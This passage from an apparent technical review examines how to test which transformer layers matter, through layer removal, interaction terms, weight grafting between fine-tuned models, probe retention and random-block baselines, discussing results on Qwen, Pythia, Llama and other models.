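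*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports a stricter test, on maths questions at five levels of difficulty. For each question, a search tried many ways of skipping and repeating blocks of Qwen3-8B and used the correct answer to identify which ones worked. On the easiest level, it found a successful edit for 88.5% of the questions, while the intact model answered 48.2% correctly. The researchers then took promising edits from the search, chose the best one on separate validation questions and applied it unchanged to 500 new questions. Accuracy on the easiest level was again 48.2%, and the average across all five levels was 33.0%, against 33.5% for the intact model. Most of the search's success had come from using the correct answers to choose a different edit for every question.

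Even a gain that survives new questions may have little to do with reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, one fixed edit raised accuracy on the second level from 51.6% to 62.0% because the model now gave its answer before the 50-token limit cut it off. On MMLU-Pro, the researchers shuffled the answer options and found that edits which had corrected Qwen3-8B's mistakes now did worse than no edit. Those edits had made the model favour the position of the right answer. They came from a search on individual questions, while the gain from layers 18 to 22 came from the whole-test sweep, so the finding doesn't refute that gain. Still, a shuffled retest is worth running before anyone builds on it.

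If the best block still improves results on new questions, the change helps this model on this kind of test. The block's edges may still be arbitrary, since overlapping blocks often do almost as well, and its width may not matter unless other blocks of the same width do worse. The ability also may not reside in the block, because a second pass through it could help by strengthening a signal that earlier layers computed.

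### Why single-layer effects do not add up

If the effect of removing a block were the sum of the effects of removing each of its layers alone, testing blocks would take much less computing. A small experiment on T5-base shows how far off that sum can be. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) removed layers from the part of the model that writes the output and scored its summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. The intact model scored 24.94.

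| Layers removed | ROUGE-L points lost | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | – |
| 2 | 0.64 | – |
| 3 | 0.45 | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.47 | 1.23 |

Removing the first two layers together lowers the score less than removing either alone, while removing all three lowers it by over three times the sum of their separate drops. With only 50 summaries, the smallest differences could easily be noise, but the jump to 4.47 with all three removed is harder to dismiss. Onyshchuk and colleagues go too far in calling the three layers jointly indispensable, since the model kept 82% of its score without them and the paper gives no results for other blocks of three.

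Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed blocks from a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, which has a perplexity of 19.3 on Wikipedia text when intact. Perplexity rose to 178.5 without layers 1 and 2 and to 4,858.9 without layers 1 to 3, but only to 785.4 without layers 1 to 4. Adding up positive single-layer scores cannot account for this improvement from removing a fourth layer, because the total would increase with every layer removed.

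### The interaction between two layers

Kim and Lim give an exact expression for what two layers produce only together. Take two neighbouring layers, i followed by j, and let h be the stream that enters the first. Write F for the stream that comes out when only the listed layers run and the other is bypassed:

F(none) = h

F(i) = h + gᵢ(h)

F(j) = h + gⱼ(h)

F(i, j) = h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))

In the last line, layer j works on a stream that already contains layer i's update. To isolate the effect of that, start with the result of both layers and subtract the result of each one alone. This subtracts h twice, so add it back once:

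U(i, j) = F(i, j) − F(i) − F(j) + F(none) = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

The interaction U is the change in layer j's update caused by the presence of layer i. U is zero if layer j's update is the same with or without layer i.

In a toy example with single numbers in place of vectors, let h = 1, let layer i always add 2, and let layer j add half of its input. Both layers together give 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, layer i alone gives 3, and layer j alone gives 1.5. The interaction is 4.5 − 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 1, which is the difference between the 1.5 that layer j adds after layer i and the 0.5 it adds without layer i.

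Now compare removals. Taking out layer i lowers the output from 4.5 to 1.5, a change of 3. Taking out layer j lowers it to 3, a change of 1.5. These add up to 4.5, but removing both layers changes the output by only 3.5. The general reason is easy to see from the equations:

effect of removing i = gᵢ(h) + U

effect of removing j = gⱼ(h) + U

effect of removing both = gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h) + U

The sum of the single removals counts the interaction twice. It overstates the block's effect when U points the same way as the updates and understates it when U opposes them.

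This analysis covers only the stream at the end of the block. Every later layer and then the scoring rule affect how a change in that stream alters the measured loss or ROUGE-L score, and both steps are nonlinear. Effects on task scores may therefore not be additive even when U is zero.

### Interactions among more layers

With three layers, the result of running all of them also contains the interactions within each pair. To isolate what needs all three, subtract the results of the pairs, add back the single layers and subtract the untouched stream:

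U(1, 2, 3) = F(1, 2, 3) − F(1, 2) − F(1, 3) − F(2, 3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none).

The same pattern, known as inclusion–exclusion, works for any set T of k layers. Add up F(S) over every subset S of T, with a plus sign if S leaves out an even number of layers and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. This takes 2ᵏ partial runs, or 64 for six layers. (The T5 results cannot go into the formula, because they lack the scores for removing layers 1 and 3 and layers 2 and 3.)

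Each subset without the last layer pairs up with the same subset plus that layer, and the difference between the two is an update by the last layer. For three layers this gives

U(1, 2, 3) = g₃(F(1, 2)) − g₃(F(1)) − g₃(F(2)) + g₃(h).

So the interaction is always a combination of the last layer's updates on different inputs. Kim and Lim divide its length by the length of the update that this layer writes when all the other layers are present. A value of 0.5 means the interaction is half as long as that update. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the update.

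They measured this ratio in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in OLMo-1B and in Amber-7B. The developers of all three families have published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The measurements covered every run of two to six neighbouring layers in each model, giving 35 combinations of model and run length. In all 35, the interaction had grown by the last checkpoint. The smallest increase was 1.6-fold, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B.

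The increase was much larger for wider blocks. In Pythia-6.9B, the ratio for pairs went from 0.30 before training to 0.54, while for six layers it went from 0.02 to 1.40. At the start, each additional layer roughly halved the interaction, and training removed this decline. Amber-7B changed less, with six-layer interactions reaching only 0.37. (For OLMo and Amber the starting point is the earliest published checkpoint, which had already had some training.)

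The growth for pairs is good evidence that later layers come to depend on what earlier ones write. The six-layer numbers need more caution because each combines 32 updates, 31 of which were computed with one or more layers missing from the stream. Erratic responses to this unfamiliar input would make the interaction larger even if the layers didn't work together in normal use.

### Deleting the interaction

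To test whether the interaction matters for predictions, Kim and Lim ran the block normally, subtracted U from the stream immediately after it, and let the remaining layers run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place, so that the size of the change could not explain any difference in damage.

Deleting the interaction raised perplexity more than deleting the random vector in all 35 combinations, but the size of the gap varied widely. For blocks of three in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the interaction raised perplexity 809-fold, while deleting the random vector raised it twofold. For blocks of five in Pythia-410M, the increases were 6.4-fold and 5.9-fold. In Amber-7B, deleting three-layer interactions raised perplexity 1.8-fold, and deleting the random vector hardly raised it.

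The direction of the interaction clearly matters, but a random vector is a weak control. The residual stream in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction will mostly miss the few that matter for a given prediction. The interaction comes from a layer's actual updates, so it probably lies in directions that later layers use. A harder test would subtract a part of the same layer's update that has the same norm but does not depend on the other layers. Without that comparison, the result shows that the interaction is important to the output, but not that it is more important than the rest of the layer's update.

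### When similar layers are costly to remove

Methods such as those of Men and Gromov assume that a block is expendable if the stream looks much the same before and after it. Kim and Lim tested a related similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. They removed blocks of two, three and four layers and checked whether high similarity and weak interaction each went with low damage.

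In the Pythia models and OLMo, similarity was a useful guide. Its rank correlation with damage ran from −0.44 to −0.81, where −1 would mean that the most similar blocks were always the cheapest to remove. In Amber-7B the correlations were +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07, so similarity said nothing about cost. It even got the extremes the wrong way round:

| Block width | Perplexity without the most similar block | Perplexity without the least similar block |
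|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 34.8 |

The intact Amber model has a perplexity of 11.0. The most similar blocks were deep in the stack, between layers 26 and 29, where a pruning method would probably have started removing layers. The prediction can still depend on a small change to the residual stream.

Interaction strength did better in Amber, with correlations of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.32 (here a positive value is the useful one). But it is not a general replacement, because each measure gave the stronger correlation in nine of the 18 comparisons across the other six models. Weak interaction also does not always mean a block is safe to remove, since its layers may each contribute a lot on their own. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest interaction of any neighbouring pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the pair with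 the strongest interaction raised it to only 90.6.

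## Keeping only one layer or band

A retention test examines how much a band could do without the other layers, whereas a removal test measures what the model loses without the band. The result of a retention test depends on whether the experimenter keeps the layers themselves, the changes that fine-tuning made to their weights, or the signals that an outside program reads from them.

### Why a few layers alone usually fail

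The most literal retention test keeps a single layer, such as layer 15 of a 32-layer model, and bypasses the rest. In an ordinary pretrained model, this should produce nonsense whichever layer is kept. Layer 15, for example, would receive raw token embeddings, which it never received in training. Its output would then be converted directly into token probabilities by a step trained on the last layer's output.

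*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports that in many recent open models, the middle layers barely change the residual stream, while the last layer changes it sharply. Keeping only a middle layer would therefore change the embedding slightly and omit the large update that normally comes just before the prediction.

When every band scores at the floor, the test cannot distinguish between them. A score of zero for layers 10 to 14 would not be evidence that those layers do little, because layers 20 to 24 would also score zero.

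Models trained without certain parts behave very differently from models that lose those parts after training. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes models trained from scratch with feed-forward networks in only some layers. Concentrating these networks in the middle 70% of layers tended to give better results on several tasks than the standard design. So a transformer can work without feed-forward networks in its first and last layers if it is trained that way from the start. Removing them from a trained model mostly measures how much the other layers have come to rely on them.

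Retention tests are more informative when everything outside the band still works. In a graft, the other layers belong to the host, a complete model that already writes fluent text. In a test of signals, the whole model runs as usual, and the program reading it uses only some of the layers.

### Two effects from four scores

Let M(S) be the score when the experimenter keeps only the set S. In a graft, S is the set of layers that come from the fine-tuned model, called the donor. M(none) is then the score of the untouched host, and M(all) is the donor's score. (This ignores the embeddings, which normally stay the host's.) For a program that reads signals, M(none) is the score from guessing. A band B has two effects:

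removal effect = M(all) − M(all without B)

retention effect = M(B) − M(none)

Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy models show how much the result of removing a layer can differ from the result of keeping only that layer. In one model, two layers hold the same fact, and in the other, neither layer is useful alone. Each model scores 1 for a correct answer.

| | M(none) | M(1) | M(2) | M(1, 2) | Removal effect of layer 1 | Retention effect of layer 1 |
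|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In each model, layer 2 has the same values as layer 1, so a researcher who ran only one of the tests would dismiss both layers of one model.

Subtracting one effect from the other gives

removal − retention = M(all) − M(all without B) − M(B) + M(none).

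This quantity has the same form as Kim and Lim's interaction between two layers, with the band and the rest of the stack in place of the two layers and a test score in place of the residual stream. A negative value means the band and the other layers can partly replace each other, and a positive value means they depend on each other. It is −1 in the toy model with duplicate facts and +1 in the one whose layers depend on each other. If it is zero, the two tests agree. A study that reports only one of the effects can't show which of these cases holds.

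### Copying weights instead of activations

Fine-tuning adds an update Δ to the weights θ of layer ℓ, giving θ + Δ. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this notation for a method that learns Δ on a base model and then adds it to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A graft in the stricter sense copies the donor's full weights, θ + Δ, into the host.

If the donor was fine-tuned from the host, adding the donor's update and copying its weights give the same result. They differ when the host has its own fine-tuning update, Γ. Adding the donor's update then gives θ + Γ + Δ, whereas copying gives θ + Δ and erases whatever the host had learned from fine-tuning in those layers. A copied band can therefore lower the score even if it carries something useful.

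Copying activations is also a different test, because the copied values already include what earlier layers computed, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

An experiment in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) illustrates the problem. The researchers gave a 12-layer model a prompt that mentions a name twice. At the second mention, they replaced the residual stream with the one from a prompt that has a different name there. This had an effect in each of the four three-layer bands they tested, though a weaker one in the last. The same result would be expected if information about the name stays in the stream through most of the layers, so it reveals little about which layers process that information.

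To avoid this problem, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, copied weights instead. They fine-tuned four small models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. They applied the grafted weights only at chosen tokens and used the pretrained weights for the rest of the sentence.

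Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them only at the other positions gave almost no correct answers. Together, the two positions were therefore nearly sufficient and also necessary. However, they could sometimes replace each other, since one was enough for some models and sentences.

To locate the facts by depth as well, they restricted the graft to particular weights at the last token. In the Gemma and Llama models, grafting only the feed-forward networks and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the fine-tuned performance. These models have 18 and 16 layers, so the last quarter is only four or five layers.

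The choice of host limits this result. The host had already been trained on the same kinds of sentences, but with each pair of actors in the opposite order. Models that learn "A starred with B" tend not to learn "B starred with A", so this host had learned how to do the task but not the answers. When Nief and colleagues used the plain pretrained model as host, it also needed fine-tuned attention weights at both the first name and the last token. So the late band could supply a fact to a model that was already able to use it, but did not contain everything the task required. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, recall at the last token was much weaker.

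### Grafting a reasoning band

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest retention test of a depth band. The test used six sets of matched models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set has a base model, an instruction-tuned host and a reasoning-trained donor.

The researchers chose the band without looking at graft results. They recorded activations at 11 points in every layer while the base and reasoning models read 87 maths problems (MATH-87). They compared all pairs of points using CKA, the similarity measure that Kim and Lim also tested. Next, they used diffusion-map embedding, a technique from brain imaging, to give each point a coordinate that summarises which other points it resembles. Finally, they aligned the two models' coordinates, averaged them within each layer, and measured how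 far each layer had shifted between the base and reasoning models.

The band was the longest run of neighbouring layers whose smoothed shift reached at least 70% of the peak, with a minimum width of about 15% of the model's layers. For Llama 8B this rule selected 15 of the 32 layers, so the researchers raised the threshold to 85%, which selected eight. A layer's shift was almost uncorrelated with how much its weights had changed (median rank correlation −0.014 across twelve comparisons).

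They then copied all the weights in the band from donor to host, without further training. The table shows the change in the host's accuracy, in percentage points, on MATH-87 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Host | Layers in stack | Grafted band | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 26 | 16–24 | +3.8 | +9.2 | +11.9 |
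| Qwen 7B | 28 | 12–18 | +0.8 | +5.6 | +7.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 34 | 25–31 | +0.8 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 15–22 | +6.9 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 48 | 25–31 | +3.8 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| Ministral 14B | 40 | 16–21 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +4.2 |
| Average | | | +3.2 | +4.2 | +5.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the three averages run from 0.8 to 5.6, from 1.8 to 6.6 and from 1.2 to 9.1. They cover only the variation across three rounds of answers to the same problems, so they don't show how much the averages would vary with other problems or models. Some individual gains are tiny. An increase of 0.8 on MATH-87 is two more correct answers out of 261.

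### The same graft at other depths

If grafting any band produced the same gain, the gain would be little evidence that the chosen band is special. Lee and colleagues therefore moved a graft of the same width through the stack two layers at a time. Average accuracy rose as the graft overlapped more with the chosen band, and grafts that missed the band entirely made the hosts perform worse. The chosen band beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of host and test, but the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight.

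On MATH-87, half of this advantage comes from grafts at other depths lowering the host's score. The chosen band scored 6.4 points higher than the other positions on average, but only 3.2 points higher than the untouched host.

Tracking individual problems separates the gains from the damage. With the chosen band, hosts still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for grafts that did not overlap it. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%. Llama 8B was the most fragile host, keeping 80.1% of its solved problems with the chosen band and 56.1% with the others. (Since the models sampled their answers at random, even an untouched host would lose some problems on a second attempt.)

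The chosen band's advantage came from more than a safe position in the middle of the stack. In five hosts, it beat a central band of the same width in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average over all 15. In the sixth, Ministral 14B, the chosen band was the central one. The chosen band also beat bands centred on the layers whose weights had changed most, in all 18 comparisons.

The band's edges are less certain. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 60% would have moved the Ministral 8B band from layers 25–31 to layers 2–9. Measuring the shift from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model selects entirely different layers in all three Ministral sets. The grafts that Lee and colleagues tried near those alternative layers did worse than the chosen band, which supports their choice of band more than the rule they used to select it.

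The text used to find the band also mattered. Bands chosen from a model's shift on AIME problems were less useful, even for AIME. On AIME 2025, such a band beat the average of three random bands in only one of six hosts. Lee and colleagues suggest that useful changes are easier to see on problems within a model's abilities.

Longer answers might explain some of the improvement, because reasoning training makes models write more and the grafts carried over some of this tendency. To test this, the researchers made five untouched hosts keep writing by appending the word "Wait" whenever they stopped too early. On MATH-87, the milder version of this treatment did better than the graft in Ministral 8B and Ministral 14B. On AIME, the graft did better in every host except Llama 8B, which solved almost nothing under any condition. Length alone could therefore plausibly explain some of the MATH-87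 gains, but not most of the AIME gains.

A separate experiment with OLMo 3 7B covered the model's depth more fully, but its results were less tidy. The host was the base model from which the donor's training had started, so the graft could not erase any earlier fine-tuning. Grafting the chosen band, layers 8 to 14, raised MATH-87 accuracy by 8.0 points. But ten of the 13 bands tested also raised it, and layers 22 to 28 produced the largest gain, 11.5 points. Layers 24 to 30, only two positions higher, lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

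When taken from the donor at 8,000 training steps, that last band raised the host's average from 34.7 to 42.3 correct answers out of 87. The same band from the end of training lowered the average to 12.3, probably because the donor's late layers had come to depend on a residual stream that the base model doesn't produce. A band can therefore score poorly when grafted because it no longer fits the host, even if fine-tuning left something useful in it.

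### How much of the donor's advantage survives

A band can improve the host without being sufficient for the donor's ability, so a test of sufficiency has to compare the gain with the whole gap between host and donor. Lee and colleagues report the numbers for 413 further maths problems that were not used to choose the bands, with each problem answered once.

| Model set | Host (%) | Host with grafted band (%) | Donor (%) |
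|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 85.5 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5 | 85.5 | 93.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B | 50.1 | 53.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.0 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

The graft helped in five of the six hosts, which is good evidence that the gains were not peculiar to the 87 problems behind the selection. The amounts are modest, though. In Llama 8B the donor is 35.9 points ahead of the host, and the band recovers about a tenth of that. It recovers about a fifth in Qwen 7B and a sixth in Qwen 14B. These bands make up between 15% and 25% of their stacks, so none of them carries much more of the donor's advantage than its width would suggest. (The comparison is rough, because accuracy need not rise evenly as more layers come from the donor.)

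The Ministral results don't fit the idea that a share of the donor's ability survives in the graft. The 8B and 14B donors scored below their hosts on these problems, and the grafted 3B model scored above both its host and its donor. On AIME, the Ministral grafts also made progress on problems that neither parent usually solved. The band seems to work with the host's remaining layers to produce new ability, which a retention score counts as if it came from the donor.

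The band also did not transfer every difference between the donor and the host. In five sets, the donor reasoning model scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher than the host on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Grafting changed the host's TriviaQA score by between −5.0 and +2.8 points, so it stayed closer to the host's original score than to the donor's.

### A medical band exchanged in both directions

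All the experiments so far put donor weights into a host. Lee and colleagues also ran one exchange in the opposite direction, which supplies all four scores for the formulas. The host was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the donor was UltraMedical, a medical version of that model. The selection method picked layers 13 to 18. The test was 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA.

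| Layers from the medical model | Score | MedQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | M(none) | 63.16 |
| 13–18 only | M(B) | 69.60 |
| All except 13–18 | M(all without B) | 73.84 |
| All | M(all) | 72.98 |

The retention effect is 69.60 − 63.16 = 6.44 points, so six of the 32 layers recover about two thirds of the 9.82-point gap between the two models. The removal effect is 72.98 − 73.84 = −0.86 points, so the medical model did slightly better without its medical weights in the band. The 95% interval for that change includes zero, so removing them made no clear difference.

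Removal minus retention is −7.30, close to the result for the toy model in which two layers hold the same fact. Medical training evidently left useful changes both inside and outside layers 13 to 18, and either set alone produces most of the improvement. A removal test alone would have suggested that the band was irrelevant to medicine.

But the exchange doesn't show that these six layers are special. Lee and colleagues did not report medical grafts at other positions, and another six-layer band might have done as well if the useful changes are spread widely. The medical model also answered each question only once.

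Grafting weights from the Llama reasoning model into UltraMedical at layers 10 to 17 gave the largest gain in maths of the positions tested. Medical accuracy was unchanged because 134 answers went from wrong to right and another 134 from right to wrong. Grafting at the original reasoning band, layers 15 to 22, gave a smaller gain in maths but preserved 90.7% of the correct medical answers, against 85.6% for layers 10 to 17.

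### Keeping the signals from some layers

A third kind of retention test leaves the model unchanged and limits what an outside program can read from it. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) built a program that predicts whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. The program adds a fixed reply such as "Sure" after the question and calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the likelihood of that reply. A small classifier then compares each layer's gradient with the average gradient for questions the model had answered correctly or incorrectly.

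They tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With every layer available, the classifier was right about 73% to 78% of the time on TriviaQA questions. Correct and incorrect answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, are typical:

| Layers available to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 28 | 76.8 |
| First 20 | 76.1 |
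| Last 20 | 76.6 |
| First 5 | 74.6 |
| Last 5 | 75.7 |

Kamat and colleagues report that keeping any unbroken run of at least a third of the layers lowers the score by no more than 2 to 3 points. The runs they list are all at the start or end of the stack, so the claim is untested for bands in the middle. They also conclude that the final five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal, but by the same measure the first five hold 96% to 97%. Both figures look high partly because guessing alone would score 50%.

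Keeping only the last five layers gives a retention effect of 75.7 − 50 = 25.7 points, yet removing the last eight, which include those five, lowers the score by only 0.7 points. The first five layers share none with the last five but have a retention effect of 24.6 points, so nearly the same information is available at both ends.

The way gradients are computed helps explain this. If a weight matrix W multiplies an input a, its gradient is δaᵀ, where δ is an error signal passed back from the output through every later layer. The input a has passed through every earlier layer. A gradient from layer 3 therefore reflects the computation of the whole stack, and a classifier that sees gradients from only the first five layers also uses the computation of later layers.

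Reading activations avoids that complication, since the residual stream at layer 3 doesn't depend on layer 4. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used activations to detect whether a passage had probably been in a model's training data. They ran the model with and without the passage in its prompt and reduced the difference in the residual stream at each layer to one number. A simple classifier then combined these numbers.

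They treated Wikipedia passages from before 20 March 2017 as training data and passages from after 1 February 2018 as unseen. They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen older passage above a randomly chosen newer one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over nine models, the best single layer scored 0.700 and the full set of layers scored 0.835, so combining layers helped.

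When Yu and colleagues dropped one layer at a time from the full classifier, no omission lowered the AUC by more than 0.006 in any of the four models they tested this way. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out layer 14 raised the AUC from 0.793 to 0.853, even though layer 14 was the best layer to use alone.

The best layer may not be needed if other layers carry the same signal, as in the toy model with duplicate facts. Leaving it out may even help, because the classifier then has one fewer noisy input to fit. Chance could also account for part of the 0.060, since there were only 250 passages and several omissions to choose from.

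These results don't show that the model could do without layer 14. When the classifier ignores that layer, the model still runs it, and the layer's update is still in the stream that the classifier reads at later layers. Yu and colleagues make the same point. In another of their experiments, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, omitting any one layer's number lowered the classifier's AUC by at most 0.006, but adding a little random noise to the stream at layer 6 lowered it from 0.948 to 0.648, because the noise passed into every later layer and distorted the numbers there too.

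## Random contiguous blocks as a baseline

A band's score on a removal or retention test is hard to interpret without knowing how other bands would score. The null hypothesis is that the band's position makes no difference, so any block of the same width would give the same result. To test this, a researcher runs the same experiment on many other blocks of that width.

### The procedure

1. Choose the width w, the intervention and the score.
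2. List every allowed block. A stack of L layers contains L − w + 1 blocks of width w.
3. Apply the same intervention to each block and score it on the same text. If this takes too much computing, draw start positions at random, without repeats.
4. Find where the chosen band falls in the distribution of scores.

In the invented example from the first section, bypassing layers 10 to 14 of a 32-layer model cut its arithmetic accuracy from 60% to 30%. That model has 28 blocks of five layers. Leaving out the two that contain the first or last layer gives the chosen band and 25 others. Suppose that 3 of the 25 do at least as much damage. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, convert such a position into a rank p-value,

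p = (b + 1) / (R + 1),

where R is the number of controls and b is the number that score at least as high as the chosen set. Here p is 4/26, or about 0.15, so the band does not stand out. (With so few blocks p cannot become very small, and the formula assumes that nobody picked the band for its high score.)

The interpretation also depends on where those three blocks are. Eight of the 25 share at least one layer with the chosen band. If the three are among those eight, the result still favours this part of the stack, and only the band's exact edges are in doubt. If they lie around layer 20, another part of the stack performs the same function or is equally fragile.

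A full block sweep already includes this baseline, because all blocks of one width lie along a single diagonal of the triangular map. Short stacks contain few blocks, and extra draws do not add more. *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports 20 random trials of two-layer blocks within a set of six layers, which contains only five such blocks.

Researchers should justify the block width they use. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tried six widths for attention knockout, a method that stops some tokens from attending to others within a window of layers. On a task about recognising speakers in video, windows of one or three layers gave small, noisy effects, and windows of eleven made the effect harder to locate. The researchers chose seven layers, which is a quarter of their 28-layer model but about a fifth of their 36-layer one. If a researcher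 tries several widths and reports the clearest result, they should also select from the same widths for the random blocks.

### Scattered layers make a poor control

Removing five scattered layers can leave five gaps in the stack, whereas removing layers 10 to 14 leaves only one. The layer after each gap receives input from an earlier layer than it did in training.

Scattered layers also interact less. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, disabled pairs of blocks in an image classifier. Nine of the 66 pairs did significantly more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, and seven of those nine were direct neighbours. (All nine also paired two blocks of the same type, so closeness may not be the whole explanation.)

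The biggest problem is that scattered draws include the first layer far more often than contiguous blocks do. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* shows how this affects an average. Of the 24 layers in its main model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, six use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, a substitute that requires less compute. The researchers removed all layers of one type, then an equal number of random layers, with five draws for each number.

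| Layers removed | Perplexity without the chosen layers | Mean perplexity without random layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (all linear attention) | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 6.5 |
| 6 (all ordinary attention) | 625 | 41,154 | 66 |

Both rows suggest that the chosen layers were unusually dispensable, but the second row's result depends on one of its five random draws, which included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, which is lower than the perplexity for the chosen layers and reverses the conclusion. The six ordinary-attention layers do not include the first layer, so a fair control should exclude it too. Averaging the loss instead of the perplexity would also have reduced the distortion, since the chosen layers have a loss of 6.44 and the five random draws average at most 7.1.

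Six layers drawn individually at random from 24 include the first layer a quarter of the time. A contiguous block of six can start in 19 places, and only one of those blocks includes the first layer. Random blocks should therefore normally exclude the first layer, and also the last in models where it is equally fragile. If the chosen band starts at the first layer, it has no fair control, because only one block of each width starts there.

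The 6.5-fold difference does not have the same flaw, since the first layer is among the 18 linear-attention layers, but it is still hard to use. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 250,000 the same probability would have a perplexity of 250,000, so both removals left a model that could no longer predict text. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same after both removals, at 20.2% without the chosen layers and 19.9% without random ones, compared with about 48% for the intact model.

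The researchers also repeated the random removals on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer with 24 layers. Removing six random layers multiplied its perplexity by about 640,000 on average, compared with 5,400 for the hybrid. They suggest that hybrids tolerate damage better. That may be true, but each average comes from five draws of scattered layers, so it again depends heavily on how many of those draws included the first layer.

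Random contiguous blocks are suitable controls for a contiguous band, but scattered layers need controls that are also scattered. Methods that score layers one at a time often choose scattered layers, as *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found when such a ranking missed the best band for detecting hallucinations.

### Should the blocks come from the same depth?

Ablation damage can depend so strongly on depth that a band stands out only because it is early. The hybrid-model researchers also studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, in which every layer runs attention alongside a Mamba path, another substitute for attention. They switched off the Mamba path in one third of the layers at a time. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 56.8% to 25.5% with the early third switched off, 45.4% with the middle third and 53.8% with the late third. Ablating almost any early band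 in this model would therefore cause more damage than ablating most random blocks.

For a claim about particular layers, the right test is to compare the band with random blocks from a similar depth, because this shows whether the band is unusual for its depth. Random blocks from anywhere in the stack show whether it is unusual for the model as a whole.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran both comparisons, on single directions in the residual stream. For each of 17 concepts, such as sarcasm and urgency, Henry collected about 250 pairs of sentences, one that expressed the concept and one that did not. The difference between the two groups' average vectors at a layer, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction u at that layer. The ablation removes only this direction:

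h′ = h − (h · u)u.

The score is how much closer together the two groups of sentences are at the final layer as a result.

As a concept takes shape, its direction turns from layer to layer. Henry proposed ablating at the "handoff layer", just after a stretch of this turning, and compared this with ablating where the groups were furthest apart within the stretch. Ablating at the handoff layer did better in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, or 69.2%. Across the 29 models, p was about 0.001.

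In the original comparison, the handoff layer was never earlier than the layer it was compared with. The score is measured at the final layer, so ablating a later layer leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept. Henry then compared each handoff layer with another layer at about the same depth. The handoff layer had the advantage in only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%, p = 0.456), which is not significantly better than chance. Henry concludes that the original advantage came mostly from depth.

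An earlier version of this control gave a win rate of 94.5%. It compared a single control layer with an average of 2.57 handoff layers, because most concepts have more than one turning stretch. The control layer was also shallower on average. Failing to match the number of layers and their depth can raise a win rate from about 50% to nearly 95%.

The 53.3% result is good evidence that the handoff layer is no better than the layers around it, but it does not show that the surrounding region is ordinary. A layer at nearly the same depth is often a direct neighbour, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar concept directions.

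For thirteen models, Henry also ablated random windows of the same width anywhere after the embedding. In 169 of 221 cases (76.5%), ablating at the handoff layer brought the groups closer together than ablating the random windows did. The median effect was 1.68 times as large, but models differed widely.

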